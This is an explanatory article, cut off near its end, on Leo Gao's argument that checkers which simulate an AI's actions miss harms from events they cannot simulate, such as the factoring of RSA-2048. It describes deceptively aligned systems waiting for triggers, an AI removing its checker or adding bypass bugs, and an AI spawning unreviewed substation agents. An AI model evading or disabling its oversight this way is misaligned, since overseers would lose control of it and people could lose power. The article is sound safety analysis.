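# Checking whether an AI's actions are safe when their distant consequences cannot be simulated

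## What does it mean to check an action by simulating it?

Checking an action by simulation is a way to supervise an AI system that acts in the world rather than only answering questions. Before the AI acts, a separate program predicts the probable consequences. If these include serious harm, the program blocks the action; otherwise the AI goes ahead. Engineers check bridges and aircraft in much the same way, and power grid operators routinely use a computer model of their network to check whether it would survive losing a line or a power station.

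Simulating an action can miss some harms because they depend on events that no feasible simulation can produce, even though those events may well happen in reality. An action can look harmless in every simulated future and still help cause one of these harms. Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in two forum posts in the spring of 2022.

### The parts of the check

Suppose an AI helps run a power grid. The grid's *state* is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next: the output of each power station, the demand in each district, which lines are in service, the weather, and the software running in the control room. An *action* is anything the AI can do to change that state. For example, the AI might propose installing a new automatic controller, a program it designed that would decide every five minutes which power stations to turn up and which batteries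 to discharge.

A *world model* is a program, learned from data or written by hand, that predicts what state the world will be in after an action. Given the grid at six o'clock on Monday morning and the action "install the controller", it returns the grid at five past six. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees, uses the term in the same sense, for a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the outside world. Lightning may or may not strike a line in those five minutes, so a world model usually gives a probability, written P(s′ | s, a), for each possible next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. The simulation then draws one next state at random according to these probabilities.

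Applying the model once simulates the next five minutes, and feeding the result back in simulates the five minutes after that. Repeating this produces a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, …, called a *rollout*, which is one simulated future. The *horizon* is how far the rollout goes, in steps or in time. With five-minute steps, a one-week horizon takes 2,016 applications of the model, and a one-year horizon takes 105,120.

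The *checker* is the procedure that uses these pieces to simulate a proposed action and blocks the action if the simulation shows harm. Gao calls it "the box", a name unrelated to the older idea of keeping an AI sealed off from the outside world.

### One check from start to finish

The AI submits its proposal. The checker copies the present state of the grid into the world model, installs the controller there and simulates a week. Because the controller is a program, the checker can run its real code on simulated readings rather than guess how it would behave. The checker can also run the real AI, showing it the simulated state whenever it would have a decision to make and feeding its answer back into the simulation.

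In one rollout, nothing much happens. In another, the model samples a storm, and a high-voltage line fails at step 140, at 5:40 on Monday evening. The controller reroutes the power to a neighbouring line, which overheats and cuts out 15 minutes later, and half a city loses power.

The checker then applies its designers' test for harm to each state in the rollout. The test might be whether any hospital has lost mains power for longer than its generators can run. Grids sometimes fail without any AI involved, so the checker should also simulate the old control system in the same storm. It blocks the installation if the new controller fails the test where the old system passes, and permits it if the new controller does no worse over the whole batch of rollouts.

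Simulation can detect harm that occurs only under certain conditions. Suppose the controller contains a rule to disconnect the northern district whenever the temperature falls below minus ten degrees. A one-week rollout in June shows nothing wrong, but the rule fires in a year-long rollout that reaches January, or in a one-week rollout that starts on a cold enough day. The rule rarely takes effect, but it is easy to expose because a world model can produce cold weather with very little computation.

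### Why the idea appeals

People can run this check without understanding how the AI works. A modern AI system is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers can interpret only part of what those numbers encode. This is a serious obstacle for other safety methods. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger looked for a way to guarantee that a model never behaves unacceptably, and concluded that this would probably be very difficult without being able to look inside the model to a significant degree. The checker seems to avoid this obstacle because it examines only the consequences of each action the AI proposes.

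The controller's motive doesn't affect the result either. An action that would black out the city is refused whether the controller chose it deliberately or because of a coding error, since the rollout is the same. Hubinger's notion of acceptable behaviour, which he takes from the researcher Paul Christiano, allows honest mistakes. The stricter test is more useful to a grid operator, because the hospital loses power in both cases.

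The check also means that designers don't have to list forbidden actions. Such a list would be hard to get right for a grid, where opening a particular switch is routine on a mild night but disastrous in a storm. It would be even harder for an AI that proposes actions nobody thought of when writing the list. A rollout starts from the grid's current state, so its predicted outcome for the same switch can differ between a mild night and a storm.

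Besides being accurate, the world model should only predict. If it is a large learned system that its developers trained by rewarding outputs people liked, its forecasts may lean towards whatever produces a favourable reaction. Anyone using it to check an AI's actions would then have a second AI to worry about. LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, has built a proposal called Scientist AI around this concern. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* bases the proposal on a distinction between honestly predicting the consequences of actions and being an agent that takes them. Gao's argument holds even when the world model is an honest predictor that forecasts as well as it can.

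### What Gao takes for granted

Gao grants the checker two things, and the failure that remains is one of foresight.

The first is that the checker recognises harm when it appears in a rollout. A blackout is easy to recognise. But suppose the new controller alters the readings on the control-room screens so that they show a steady grid whatever is actually happening. A world model that has learned to predict those screens will correctly predict that they will look fine. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (December 2021), the first technical report from the research group ARC, is built around a situation of this kind. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, a planner picks actions whose predicted pictures look good, and some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. The model may in some sense "know" about the tampering, but how to train it to report such things is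 an open problem.

The first assumption is a large one, and Gao says bluntly that nobody is close to satisfying it. Doing so is a large part of what researchers call outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI an objective that matches what people want. Gao sets it aside because the first post is about inner alignment, the separate problem of whether a trained AI pursues the objective that its training was meant to instil.

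The second assumption is that the check runs during deployment, when the AI is doing its real job, as well as during training. Much of the worry about deceptive AI concerns the move from training to deployment. An AI with aims of its own might behave well while it believes it is in training, because its developers would alter it if it behaved badly, and then behave differently afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), call such a system deceptively aligned and list differences it could look for to tell training from deployment. For instance, training may take place in a simulated environment, or the system may run for a different length of time.

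If the checker also examines every action in deployment, the AI gains much less by waiting. But each real action then has to wait for a batch of rollouts. For the grid, that delay might be acceptable for a new controller, which nobody needs within the minute, but not for a response to a falling line. A competitor who skips the check will also have a faster and cheaper system. Gao mentions this competitive disadvantage and accepts it for the sake of argument.

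Gao does not assume that the world model is perfect. One reason is that the computer running the model is part of the world and cannot hold a complete copy of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of reasoning for agents that are part of their own environment, treats this as a general condition of such agents, which must rely on models that fit inside the world they describe. A grid model therefore leaves out the individual trees that might fall on the lines and uses an average fault rate instead. Engineers routinely accept omissions like this and can often correct them by comparing the model's fault rate with the real one, but Gao had in mind a kind of omission that is harder to correct.

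### Where the problem comes from

The idea came out of work on a different safety method, adversarial training. A developer trains a second AI, the adversary, to search for inputs that make the first one misbehave, then penalises the first for each case the adversary finds. Christiano, then at OpenAI, pointed out in February 2018 that such a search can always miss something. In his toy example, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, so a year of searching turns up 24 failures and a second year adds one more. The AI will keep meeting others in the real world, which is far more varied than any training procedure.

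Christiano also gave an example in which searching harder would be hopeless. An AI behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. The adversary may understand this AI completely and still be unable to write down an input that makes it misbehave. After the AI is deployed, however, someone may publish the factors. The example was in circulation by June 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues listed a factorisation of RSA-2048 among the signals that a deceptive system might wait for. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger credits the example to Christiano, who gave him guidance on the research.

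Gao's *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, whose title refers to trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, appeared on 28 March 2022. Its sequel, *Some thoughts about imperfect world modeling*, appeared on 7 April and carried the example over from inputs to actions. The adversary was missing a string of digits to show an AI, whereas the checker is missing a future event that a rollout must contain for the checker to see what follows it. A longer rollout would still lack the event, because the model cannot produce it at step 2,016 or at step 105,120.

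Both posts belong to *Alignment Stream of Thought*, a series that Gao introduces as rough work in progress, more likely than usual to be disavowed later. Gao has since revised parts of each. The first post presented the problem as one of AI systems that hide their aims, but Gao now regards it as a more general difficulty with training any system that chooses actions for their consequences. This makes the problem harder to dismiss, because the AI that designed the grid controller might have no hidden aim and might know no better than the checker what the controller would do in circumstances that neither can simulate.

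The sequel narrows the problem to actions that pass every simulation the checker can run but leave the world vulnerable to some event the checker cannot simulate. That event would lead to harm that would have been prevented before the action.

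## Which future events cannot be simulated?

The standard example is the publication of two prime numbers, and a small case shows the difficulty. Multiplying 53 by 61 by hand takes a few seconds and gives 3233. Finding the two primes from 3233 takes longer. Someone who knows only that 3233 is the product of two primes can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the first prime that leaves no remainder is the sixteenth, 53. Confirming the answer then takes one multiplication.

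RSA-2048 is the same puzzle with a 617-digit number. It is named after RSA, an encryption method whose public keys contain products of two secret primes. Each factor of RSA-2048 should have about 309 digits, and a laptop can multiply two numbers of that length in well under a millisecond. Trial division would mean testing more than 10³⁰⁵ primes to find the factors. The best published method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, is much faster but still far too slow. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks attacks on RSA, estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as the largest RSA challenge number anyone has publicly factored. A cluster that factored the smaller number in a week would need about 670 million years for RSA-2048.

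### Why a rollout cannot contain the factors

Suppose the new grid controller downloads public news feeds every five minutes. It is programmed to open every switch in the grid if a message contains two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. The checker's designers don't know about this rule, but they know that someone may factor RSA-2048 one day. They want a rollout to cover that possibility, so they add an event to the simulation in which a mathematician publishes the factors on Wednesday.

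The world model now has to supply the digits in the message, and it can use two random primes of the right length. The controller's real code multiplies them, gets a product that doesn't match the puzzle, and does nothing. The lights are still on at the end of the simulated week, so the checker permits the installation. The same thing would happen with a small puzzle such as 3233 if the simulated mathematician announced 47 and 67, whose product is 3149.

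Choosing the digits more carefully hardly helps. RSA-2048 ends in 7, so its factors must end in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9, but that leaves hundreds of digits to get right. The probability that a random prime of the right length is one of the two factors is below 1 in 10³⁰⁴. The model has far more freedom with a storm, because thousands of different storms would bring down the same line and any of them would work for the test.

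The designers might try declaring the wrong pair correct. But a rollout in which 47 times 67 equals 3233 describes something impossible, unlike one in which a storm arrives on Wednesday, and it is hard to say what else should be true in such a world. The controller might multiply the two numbers, or divide 3233 by 47 and look at the remainder, and the simulator would have to falsify every such calculation while keeping the results consistent with each other. *Embedded Agency* describes a related difficulty for agents that reason about their own choices. They sometimes have to consider logically impossible suppositions, which most existing accounts of "what would happen if" reasoning cannot handle.

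Simulating the news that someone has factored RSA-2048 is much easier than finding the factors. The world model can produce a newspaper announcing it and predict how bank managers and share prices would react, since hardly anyone would check the multiplication. It could also give the event a sensible probability, say 5 per cent within ten years. The rollout goes wrong only for things that depend on the factors' digits, such as the controller's rule.

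### Easier to recognise than to produce

Factoring is one of many problems whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. A website can instantly check a password guess against the scrambled copy it stores, but a thief who steals that copy must try one guess after another. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, although finding the proof may have taken mathematicians decades.

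An event that cannot be simulated can still be ordinary. Suppose a controller accepts emergency commands that carry its manufacturer's digital signature. Anyone can verify the signature, but creating it requires the manufacturer's secret key. The manufacturer could send a signed command on any working day. A checker without the key cannot include such a command in a rollout, so it cannot run the part of the controller's code that responds to it.

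NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, describes it as a 55-year-old problem whose resolution could upend modern cryptography. So although factoring is hard with the methods people have found so far, nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

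RSA-2048 has factors, but readers discussing Gao's first post raised a harder case, in which the trigger might not exist. They were considering whether it would be enough to describe a trigger ("the AI misbehaves if it sees X") without producing one. X may be impossible, in which case the AI will never misbehave. One commenter raised the idea of requiring a proof that X can occur, and immediately gave the counterexample of an AI that misbehaves when it sees an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros.

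SHA-512 is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file or message into a random-looking string of 512 bits. A fresh input gives all zeros with a probability of about 1 in 2⁵¹² (roughly 1 in 10¹⁵⁴), so trying inputs one at a time is hopeless. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so some outputs must come from several inputs, but a particular output, such as all zeros, may come from none.

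If SHA-512 behaves like a random function, about 256 of the 2⁵²⁰ possible 65-byte inputs have an all-zero hash. The probability that no 65-byte input has one is e⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹¹¹. This is a very good reason to believe that such an input exists, but nobody has proved it.

A checker that blocks a program only when someone can prove that its harmful trigger is possible would therefore allow the SHA-512 controller. The designers could instead block every program with a harmful branch unless someone proves that the program can never reach it. This would block the controller, but also much useful software. Grid software, for example, contains a lot of emergency shutdown code, and much of it has to be reachable.

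### Computation, information and imagination

In the case of RSA-2048, only computation is missing. The number fully determines its factors, so measuring the world further would not help, and we already know what the event would look like. Other limits on simulation have different causes.

Gao's second example is a future with faster computers, where the obstacle is again computation. Suppose the control centre will one day buy a machine a thousand times as fast as the checker's. The checker can easily simulate the delivery van. But predicting what a program on that machine would output after running for an hour could take the checker about six weeks, because only some programs have shortcuts that avoid repeating the whole computation.

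Agents smarter than the checker raise a similar problem. A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win, but anyone who could reliably predict the grandmaster's moves could play just as well. The checker can avoid this problem for the AI it is reviewing by running that AI inside the simulation. It can't run a smarter AI that another company will build in two years, because that program doesn't exist yet, so the checker lacks information as well as computation. *Embedded Agency* lists how to reason about and trust much smarter agents as an open problem.

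A model that is smaller than the world it describes, like the grid model that leaves out individual trees, is limited mainly by missing information. *Embedded Agency* points out that the true world is not among the possibilities such a model can represent, which undermines several standard theoretical guarantees about learning from evidence. In practice, though, an approximate tree is often good enough. A simulated oak that falls ten metres from where the real one will fall can still cut the same line, whereas a factor of a number is useless if one digit is wrong.

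Chaotic systems such as the weather are also hard to predict because we lack information. Small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is worthless. If the errors doubled every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead would require measurements about a thousand times as precise. But most chaotic events can still be simulated, even though they can't be predicted. The checker rarely needs to know the date of a storm, so it can generate hundreds of plausible storms and test the controller against each of them.

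Other events are left out of simulations because nobody has thought of them. For example, an update to a popular home battery might make a million units start charging in the same second. A programmer could add this to the simulation in an afternoon, and running it would take almost no compute. But it is missing from the rollouts because nobody has suggested it and nothing in the world model's data indicates that it could happen.

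### The complaint that the example is contrived

In *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, Gao argues that the real world, and the future in particular, will contain many things that nobody can predict or simulate. The factors of RSA-2048 are an especially clear example. No sensible engineer would build a grid controller that looks out for them, and Gao accepts that the example is contrived. But Gao treats it as essentially the worst case of a mismatch between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it, and expects a solution for it to work for the other cases too.

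The first half of that reply is convincing. The signed command belongs to the same class, and it is ordinary. Broken encryption could also do harm without any odd rule in the controller. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, mentions a city's electrical grid among the things that cryptography secures. If a control centre obeys commands signed with a 2048-bit RSA key, anyone who factors the number in that key can send commands that the centre will obey. The engineers who set this up may have had good intentions.

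The claim that a solution would carry over is weaker. RSA-2048 is an extreme case computationally, but its factoring is easy to imagine in advance. Everyone knows what to look for, and a two-line program could raise the alarm as soon as the factors appeared in a news feed. That alarm would not help with the home batteries. A remedy that works for RSA-2048 might work only because its designers knew the event in advance, so they would need to test it on events they hadn't been told about. The example also doesn't show how often real systems contain behaviour that depends on an event that cannot be simulated.

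### Cryptography in December 2026

*Is RSA broken?* reports that RSA-2048 was still unbroken on 1 December 2026, and no report from the following week shows that anyone has factored it. Smaller numbers have been factored. Eric Lu announced on 3 September that he had factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits, according to Cook (2026) in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored the 270-digit RSA-896 using the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

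These records came from better engineering. *Is RSA broken?* attributes them to a version of the number field sieve that runs on graphics processors, not to a mathematical breakthrough. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA cheaper. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, adds that keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure.

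Late in November, a rumour spread that an AI company had learned to factor large numbers. Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) found no public evidence for it. The papers Anthropic released on 30 November were about lattices instead. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind several new encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers.

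One of those papers describes a new attack on such standards, but the attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review reports of this kind, puts the attack at far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even for the weakest versions of the standards. Earlier attacks need fewer operations, and even those are far out of practical reach.

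A more serious warning came two days later, on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Sabin reported that it did not name the companies or the algorithms. In a joint statement quoted by Paoletto, the NSA and two other government bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

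On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected systems and are keeping their methods secret.

At first, outsiders disagreed about whether RSA was affected. Tsai (2026) collected some of the early reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the problem was in 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used alternative to RSA based on different mathematics, and thought RSA might be fine for now. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had learned something about the findings in a briefing, told people to assume that RSA was affected too.

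The *New York Times* has since reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Its sources said that Anthropic had known about it since at least October and that OpenAI reproduced it in November, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). That fits Valsorda's guess, though neither company has confirmed it.

### Unsimulable for whom, and when?

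Events that cannot be simulated now may become possible to simulate later, as this autumn's events show. In August 2026, a controller that blacks out the grid when it sees the factors of RSA-896 would have passed every rollout. Anyone who now has the factors can type them into a simulated news message and trigger the blackout. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been an equally good trigger until this year. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has now solved the problem together with Claude.

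Whether an event can be simulated also depends on the checker's hardware. Shor's algorithm could factor RSA-2048 in a manageable time on a large enough quantum computer, so a checker with such a machine could compute the factors and use them in a rollout. So far, the largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21.

What a checker can simulate depends as much on knowledge as on hardware. If the reports about elliptic curves are right, at least one company knew for weeks about a weakness that almost nobody else knew about. A checker inside that company might have been able to simulate attacks that a grid operator's checker could not, although outsiders can't tell how much computation those attacks need. The weaknesses turned up in tests of unreleased AI models, and an AI that proposes an action may be better at mathematics than the program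 that checks it. The AI could then cause an event that the checker cannot simulate.

Even beliefs about which problems are hard in general can change. CIRG mentions in passing that OpenAI has refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard family of logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. A designer who lists events that cannot be simulated therefore has to date the list and keep revising it.

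Revising the list improves later checks but does not affect actions the checker has already allowed. A checker that passed the RSA-896 controller in August would refuse it in October, but by then the controller would have been running the grid for two months.

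## Why does checking every action again before it is taken not solve the problem?

The checker failed to stop the RSA-896 controller because it examined only the controller's installation. Having it also examine every later command, just before the command takes effect, would work against the simplest kind of threat.

Suppose a mathematician publishes the factors of RSA-2048. The controller receives them through its news feed and proposes to open every switch in the grid. The checker doesn't have to find the factors itself, because its rollouts start from the present state, which now includes them. Its rollout shows the city losing power within one step, so it blocks the command.

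The same reply applies to events that nobody anticipated. If a million home batteries start charging in the same second, the meters record the jump in demand, and the next rollout starts from those readings. The designers don't need to list strange events in advance, because once the sensors have recorded an event, the checker can simulate what follows as easily as it simulates a storm.

Gao accepts that rechecking each action would catch an AI that merely turns harmful when it sees the factors. But rechecking is enough only if, when the event happens, the checker still works, the harm can only come through an action it reviews, and a safe action is still available. An earlier action can make any of these conditions false while looking harmless at the time.

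### How an earlier action defeats the later check

The crudest such action is to remove the checker. If each review takes two minutes, a controller that skips it can reroute power sooner after a line fails, so rollouts without the checker show fewer outages and lower costs. None of these rollouts contains the factors of RSA-2048, so none shows the controller opening the switches. If the checker judges its own removal as it would any other action, it will approve. The controller can then open the switches without review when the factors appear.

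The designers can prevent this by counting a missing checker as a harm in itself. But the AI might then propose an upgrade that keeps the checker but has a bug that lets some commands bypass it. Gao notes that the AI could introduce the bug deliberately or by mistake. A year of simulated weather might never expose the bug.

The AI could also leave its own code alone and propose small programs for 400 substations, so that each one can keep switching its local lines if it loses contact with the control centre. This is a sensible backup for a grid. The programs can't wait for the checker's approval, because they have to work when the connection is down. If the AI built them from the controller's code, they may contain its rule about the factors. If they do, the 400 substations will open their switches on that Wednesday even though the checker blocks the controller's command.

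To forbid the AI to create other agents, the designers must define what counts as one. A copy of the AI surely does and a fuse surely doesn't, but it is harder to classify a timer that runs a maintenance script, or a contract with a company that uses its own software. Gao expects that under any definition, the AI could comply in many ways and still leave the world in a state where the factors would set off harm. Gao gives no proof, and admits to not having thought about it very much.

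Even an intact checker that can observe everything may detect a harm too late to prevent it. Suppose the AI emails the grid's security plans to a contractor in encrypted form. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. If someone breaks the encryption in 2031, nothing the AI does then can get the plans back. Only the check before the email could have prevented the leak, and its rollouts just showed a contractor receiving a file.

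### The argument premise by premise

In Gao's summary of the problem, certain actions taken now lead to a world where bad things follow if an event that cannot be simulated happens. The full argument has five premises.

1. Some event can really happen, but the checker cannot produce it in a rollout.
2. Some action available today leads to a state in which that event would cause harm that the checker would not prevent. Without the action, the checker would have prevented it.
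3. In futures without the event, the action causes no more harm than the alternatives.
4. The checker permits an action if its rollouts show no more harm than the alternatives.
5. The event happens while the effects of the action last.

The checker permits the action because of premises 1, 3 and 4. Harm follows because of premises 2 and 5.

RSA-2048 is enough to establish the first premise, and the fourth just describes how the checker works. The second and third require only one example that satisfies both, and the substation programs provide it. The fifth is an empirical claim that could be false in any particular case. So the argument proves that a checker of this kind can fail even with a perfect test for harm. It doesn't show how often that would happen, which depends partly on whether an AI is likely to reach such states by accident.

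Checking each action again doesn't help, because the checker can simulate the blackout accurately only after the event, when the substation programs are already in place and run without its approval. Before the event, it could still refuse the programs, but it has no rollout that shows what is wrong with them.

### What makes a state vulnerable

A *vulnerable state* is a state of the world in which an unsimulable event would lead to harm that the checker no longer prevents. To make this exact, call the event E and the state s. Let h(s) be the probability that harm follows within some chosen period if E happens in state s, with the checker still reviewing whatever actions reach it. The designers also choose a small number ε, the largest risk they are willing to accept. The state s is vulnerable to E if

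h(s) > ε.

An action *makes* the world vulnerable if h is at most ε without the action and greater than ε with it. Before the AI installs the substation programs, h is close to 0 because the checker would block the command to open the switches, and afterwards h is close to 1. Whether a state is vulnerable depends on the event and the time period considered, so the same state can be vulnerable over a year but not over an hour.

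Everything can be working normally in a vulnerable state. A grid with the substation programs could run perfectly for decades if nobody ever factored RSA-2048. Vulnerability is hard to measure because h(s) depends on what *would* happen after E. The direct way to measure it is to put E into state s and run the world model forward, but that is the one rollout the checker can't produce.

Gao concludes that knowing precisely whether a world is vulnerable would essentially require simulating the event, but this is too strong in easy cases. If a programmer reads the controller's code and finds a line that opens every switch when two numbers multiply to RSA-2048, they know what the line does without knowing the numbers.

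But some code can be written so that reading it doesn't help. Suppose the controller contains a block of instructions that its programmer encrypted with a public key containing the number RSA-2048. Anyone can encrypt a message with this key, but decrypting it requires the number's factors. The controller tries every pair of numbers in its news feed and, if a pair unlocks the block, carries out the instructions inside. The grid is vulnerable if those instructions are "open every switch" but safe if they are "do nothing".

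Anyone with a fast and exact test for vulnerability could use it to find out which of the two messages the block contains, without knowing the factors. Secure encryption, by definition, makes this infeasible. So if the encryption is secure, no fast test can give the right answer for every controller.

A grid operator would presumably refuse to install a controller with an encrypted block in it. Large neural networks are harder to refuse, and their behaviour can be nearly as hard to work out from their parameters as an encrypted block's is from its code. Even for ordinary circuits, checking whether two always produce the same output can take an enormous amount of computation. The designers could give up on an exact answer and block everything that might be vulnerable, but this would also block many useful actions.

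### What the rollouts measure

Elementary probability shows how much a clean set of rollouts is worth. Let H stand for harm, and let E now mean that the event happens at some point while the action's effects last. Either E happens or it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(no E) × P(H | no E) + P(E) × P(H | E).

P(H | E) is the probability of harm given that the event happens. The rollouts contain only futures without the event, so they provide an estimate of P(H | no E) but no information about P(H | E). More rollouts reduce the sampling error in the estimate of P(H | no E). An estimate of P(E) can come from elsewhere, such as cryptographers' forecasts of when someone will factor RSA-2048.

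Since no probability is greater than 1, replacing both P(no E) and P(H | E) with 1 can only make the right-hand side larger. This gives an upper limit:

P(H) ≤ P(H | no E) + P(E).

Suppose harm occurs in one rollout in a thousand, and the event has a 5 per cent chance of happening. The true probability of harm is 0.095 per cent if the event is harmless, and 5.095 per cent, more than 50 times as high, if the event always leads to harm. Both possibilities fit the same rollouts, and a better model of storms would not help decide between them.

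The upper limit is reassuring when the event is unlikely to happen while the action's effects last. An event with a 5 per cent chance each year has about a 0.1 per cent chance in any one week. If the AI proposes charging a battery tonight and the effects are gone within a week, the event can add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the risk. The limit is much higher for installing a controller that will stay for 20 years, even if the checker uses the same one-week horizon for both actions.

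Using the limit also requires a credible estimate of P(E), which is hard to get. Equipment that relied on the methods in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses had the flaw from its first day in service, including during every test it passed. The companies are withholding even the exact dates of their discoveries, so an engineer at a power company has very little evidence for estimating how often such discoveries happen.

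The action may also change P(E). If the AI proposes lending the control centre's idle processors to a factoring project, the relevant figure is P(E) *given that action*.

The upper limit can become useless if E covers every event the checker can't simulate, instead of one that somebody has named. The manufacturer's signed commands are such events, and a busy control centre may receive one every day. P(E) is then practically 1, and every probability is at most 1 anyway. Most of these events do no harm, but that is a claim about P(H | E), and the designers would need evidence for it from outside the rollouts.

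### Two controllers

The following example has made-up numbers and no malicious code. A power company is choosing between two controllers. Controller A waits for the checker's approval before every switching operation. Controller B doesn't wait, so it restores power sooner after storms and saves the company €2 million a year. Both accept emergency commands digitally signed with the manufacturer's 2048-bit RSA key.

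The company has the checker run 10,000 rollouts of each controller, each covering 20 years. Neither controller causes a serious blackout in any rollout, so the checker permits both. The AI recommends B because it is cheaper to run.

Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance, independent of earlier years, that someone factors the number in the manufacturer's key and sends a signed command to open every switch. Controller B obeys the forged command at once, but controller A sends it to the checker, which now has a real command to simulate. The rollout shows the blackout, and the checker blocks the command.

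The probability that the event doesn't happen in 20 years is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The probability that it does is therefore about 0.64. For controller B,

P(H) = 0.36 × 0 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.64.

For controller A the last factor is 0 instead of 1, so P(H) is 0. The company has a 64 per cent chance of a citywide blackout with B and none with A, although both looked equally safe in 20,000 rollouts. If a blackout costs €1 billion, B's expected loss in the first year alone is €50 million, compared with a saving of €2 million.

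These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If half of all forged commands failed for some other reason, B's risk would be 32 per cent. If the event had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year instead of one in twenty, the risk would be about 2 per cent. At the original rate, replacing B after five years would limit the risk to 23 per cent.

Suppose the company checks controller B again every January. B passes each time because each new set of rollouts, like the first, lacks the forged command. A check after the event would catch the problem, but B will already have obeyed the command by then. Repeated checks are more useful when the harm comes some time after the event, for example when a mathematician publishes a method months before any criminal gets it working, because the company could replace B in between.

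How much this helps depends on how fast people can change the system. In its statement on the lattice results, CIRG recommends designing systems so that operators can quickly replace an individual encryption scheme. Replacement is often slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have known about the new weaknesses longer than almost anyone, plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. They originally planned to take several years.

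### Ordinary days and honest machines

The AI recommends controller B on an ordinary day, so the problem doesn't depend on the move from training to deployment. The AI may have made thousands of similar choices in training, with similar grids and weather. Its developers scored those choices by their simulated results, and the controller that didn't wait always scored higher. More training of this kind would only make the AI choose B more reliably.

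Gao treats the inability to foresee consequences as a separate problem from unfamiliar conditions, and a somewhat more fundamental one. If designers had a checker that could predict the consequences of every action, they could also run it during deployment and catch an AI that misbehaves only then.

People make the same kind of decision without any AI. A power company that buys relays today will probably keep them for decades. If the relays can verify only one kind of signature, they will still pass every acceptance test, but the company can't easily change that limitation later. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA's warning that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could create "persistent vulnerabilities" and lead to expensive hardware replacement.

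The NSA wants operators to remove older methods, but its guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken them. It suggests that larger versions of some established methods, such as RSA with 3072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap. The main reason to act now is that replacement takes a long time. A June 2026 executive order gives US government agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

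Nobody involved in that purchase has a hidden aim, and controller B can be dangerous without one. Its designers wanted faster repairs after storms, and the AI recommended it only to lower costs. The 64 per cent would be the same if the AI had been plotting a blackout. But a plotting AI would be more dangerous, because it would also look for vulnerable states and propose them even when they saved no money.

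## How many simulated futures would be enough?

The power company ran 10,000 rollouts of controller B and saw no serious blackout. Running more rollouts works well if the world model is perfect. Each rollout is then an independent draw from the futures that could really follow, and each future is as likely in the simulation as in reality.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every rollout has the same probability p of ending in harm. The probability that n rollouts all end safely is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n and lower when p is higher. So if all n rollouts end safely, the 95 per cent upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also warns that seeing no side effects doesn't show that a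 treatment has none.

For controller B the limit is 3/10,000, or a 0.03 per cent chance of a serious blackout in 20 years. A million rollouts without a serious blackout would lower it to 0.0003 per cent. But the true chance in that example was 64 per cent, so a shortage of rollouts can't have caused the error.

Even in the favourable case, a small risk per trial adds up over many trials. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives a formula for this. Let r be the unknown probability that a trial is safe, and assume that before any testing r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 (a *uniform prior*). Each trial is then like drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and is safe if the number falls below r.

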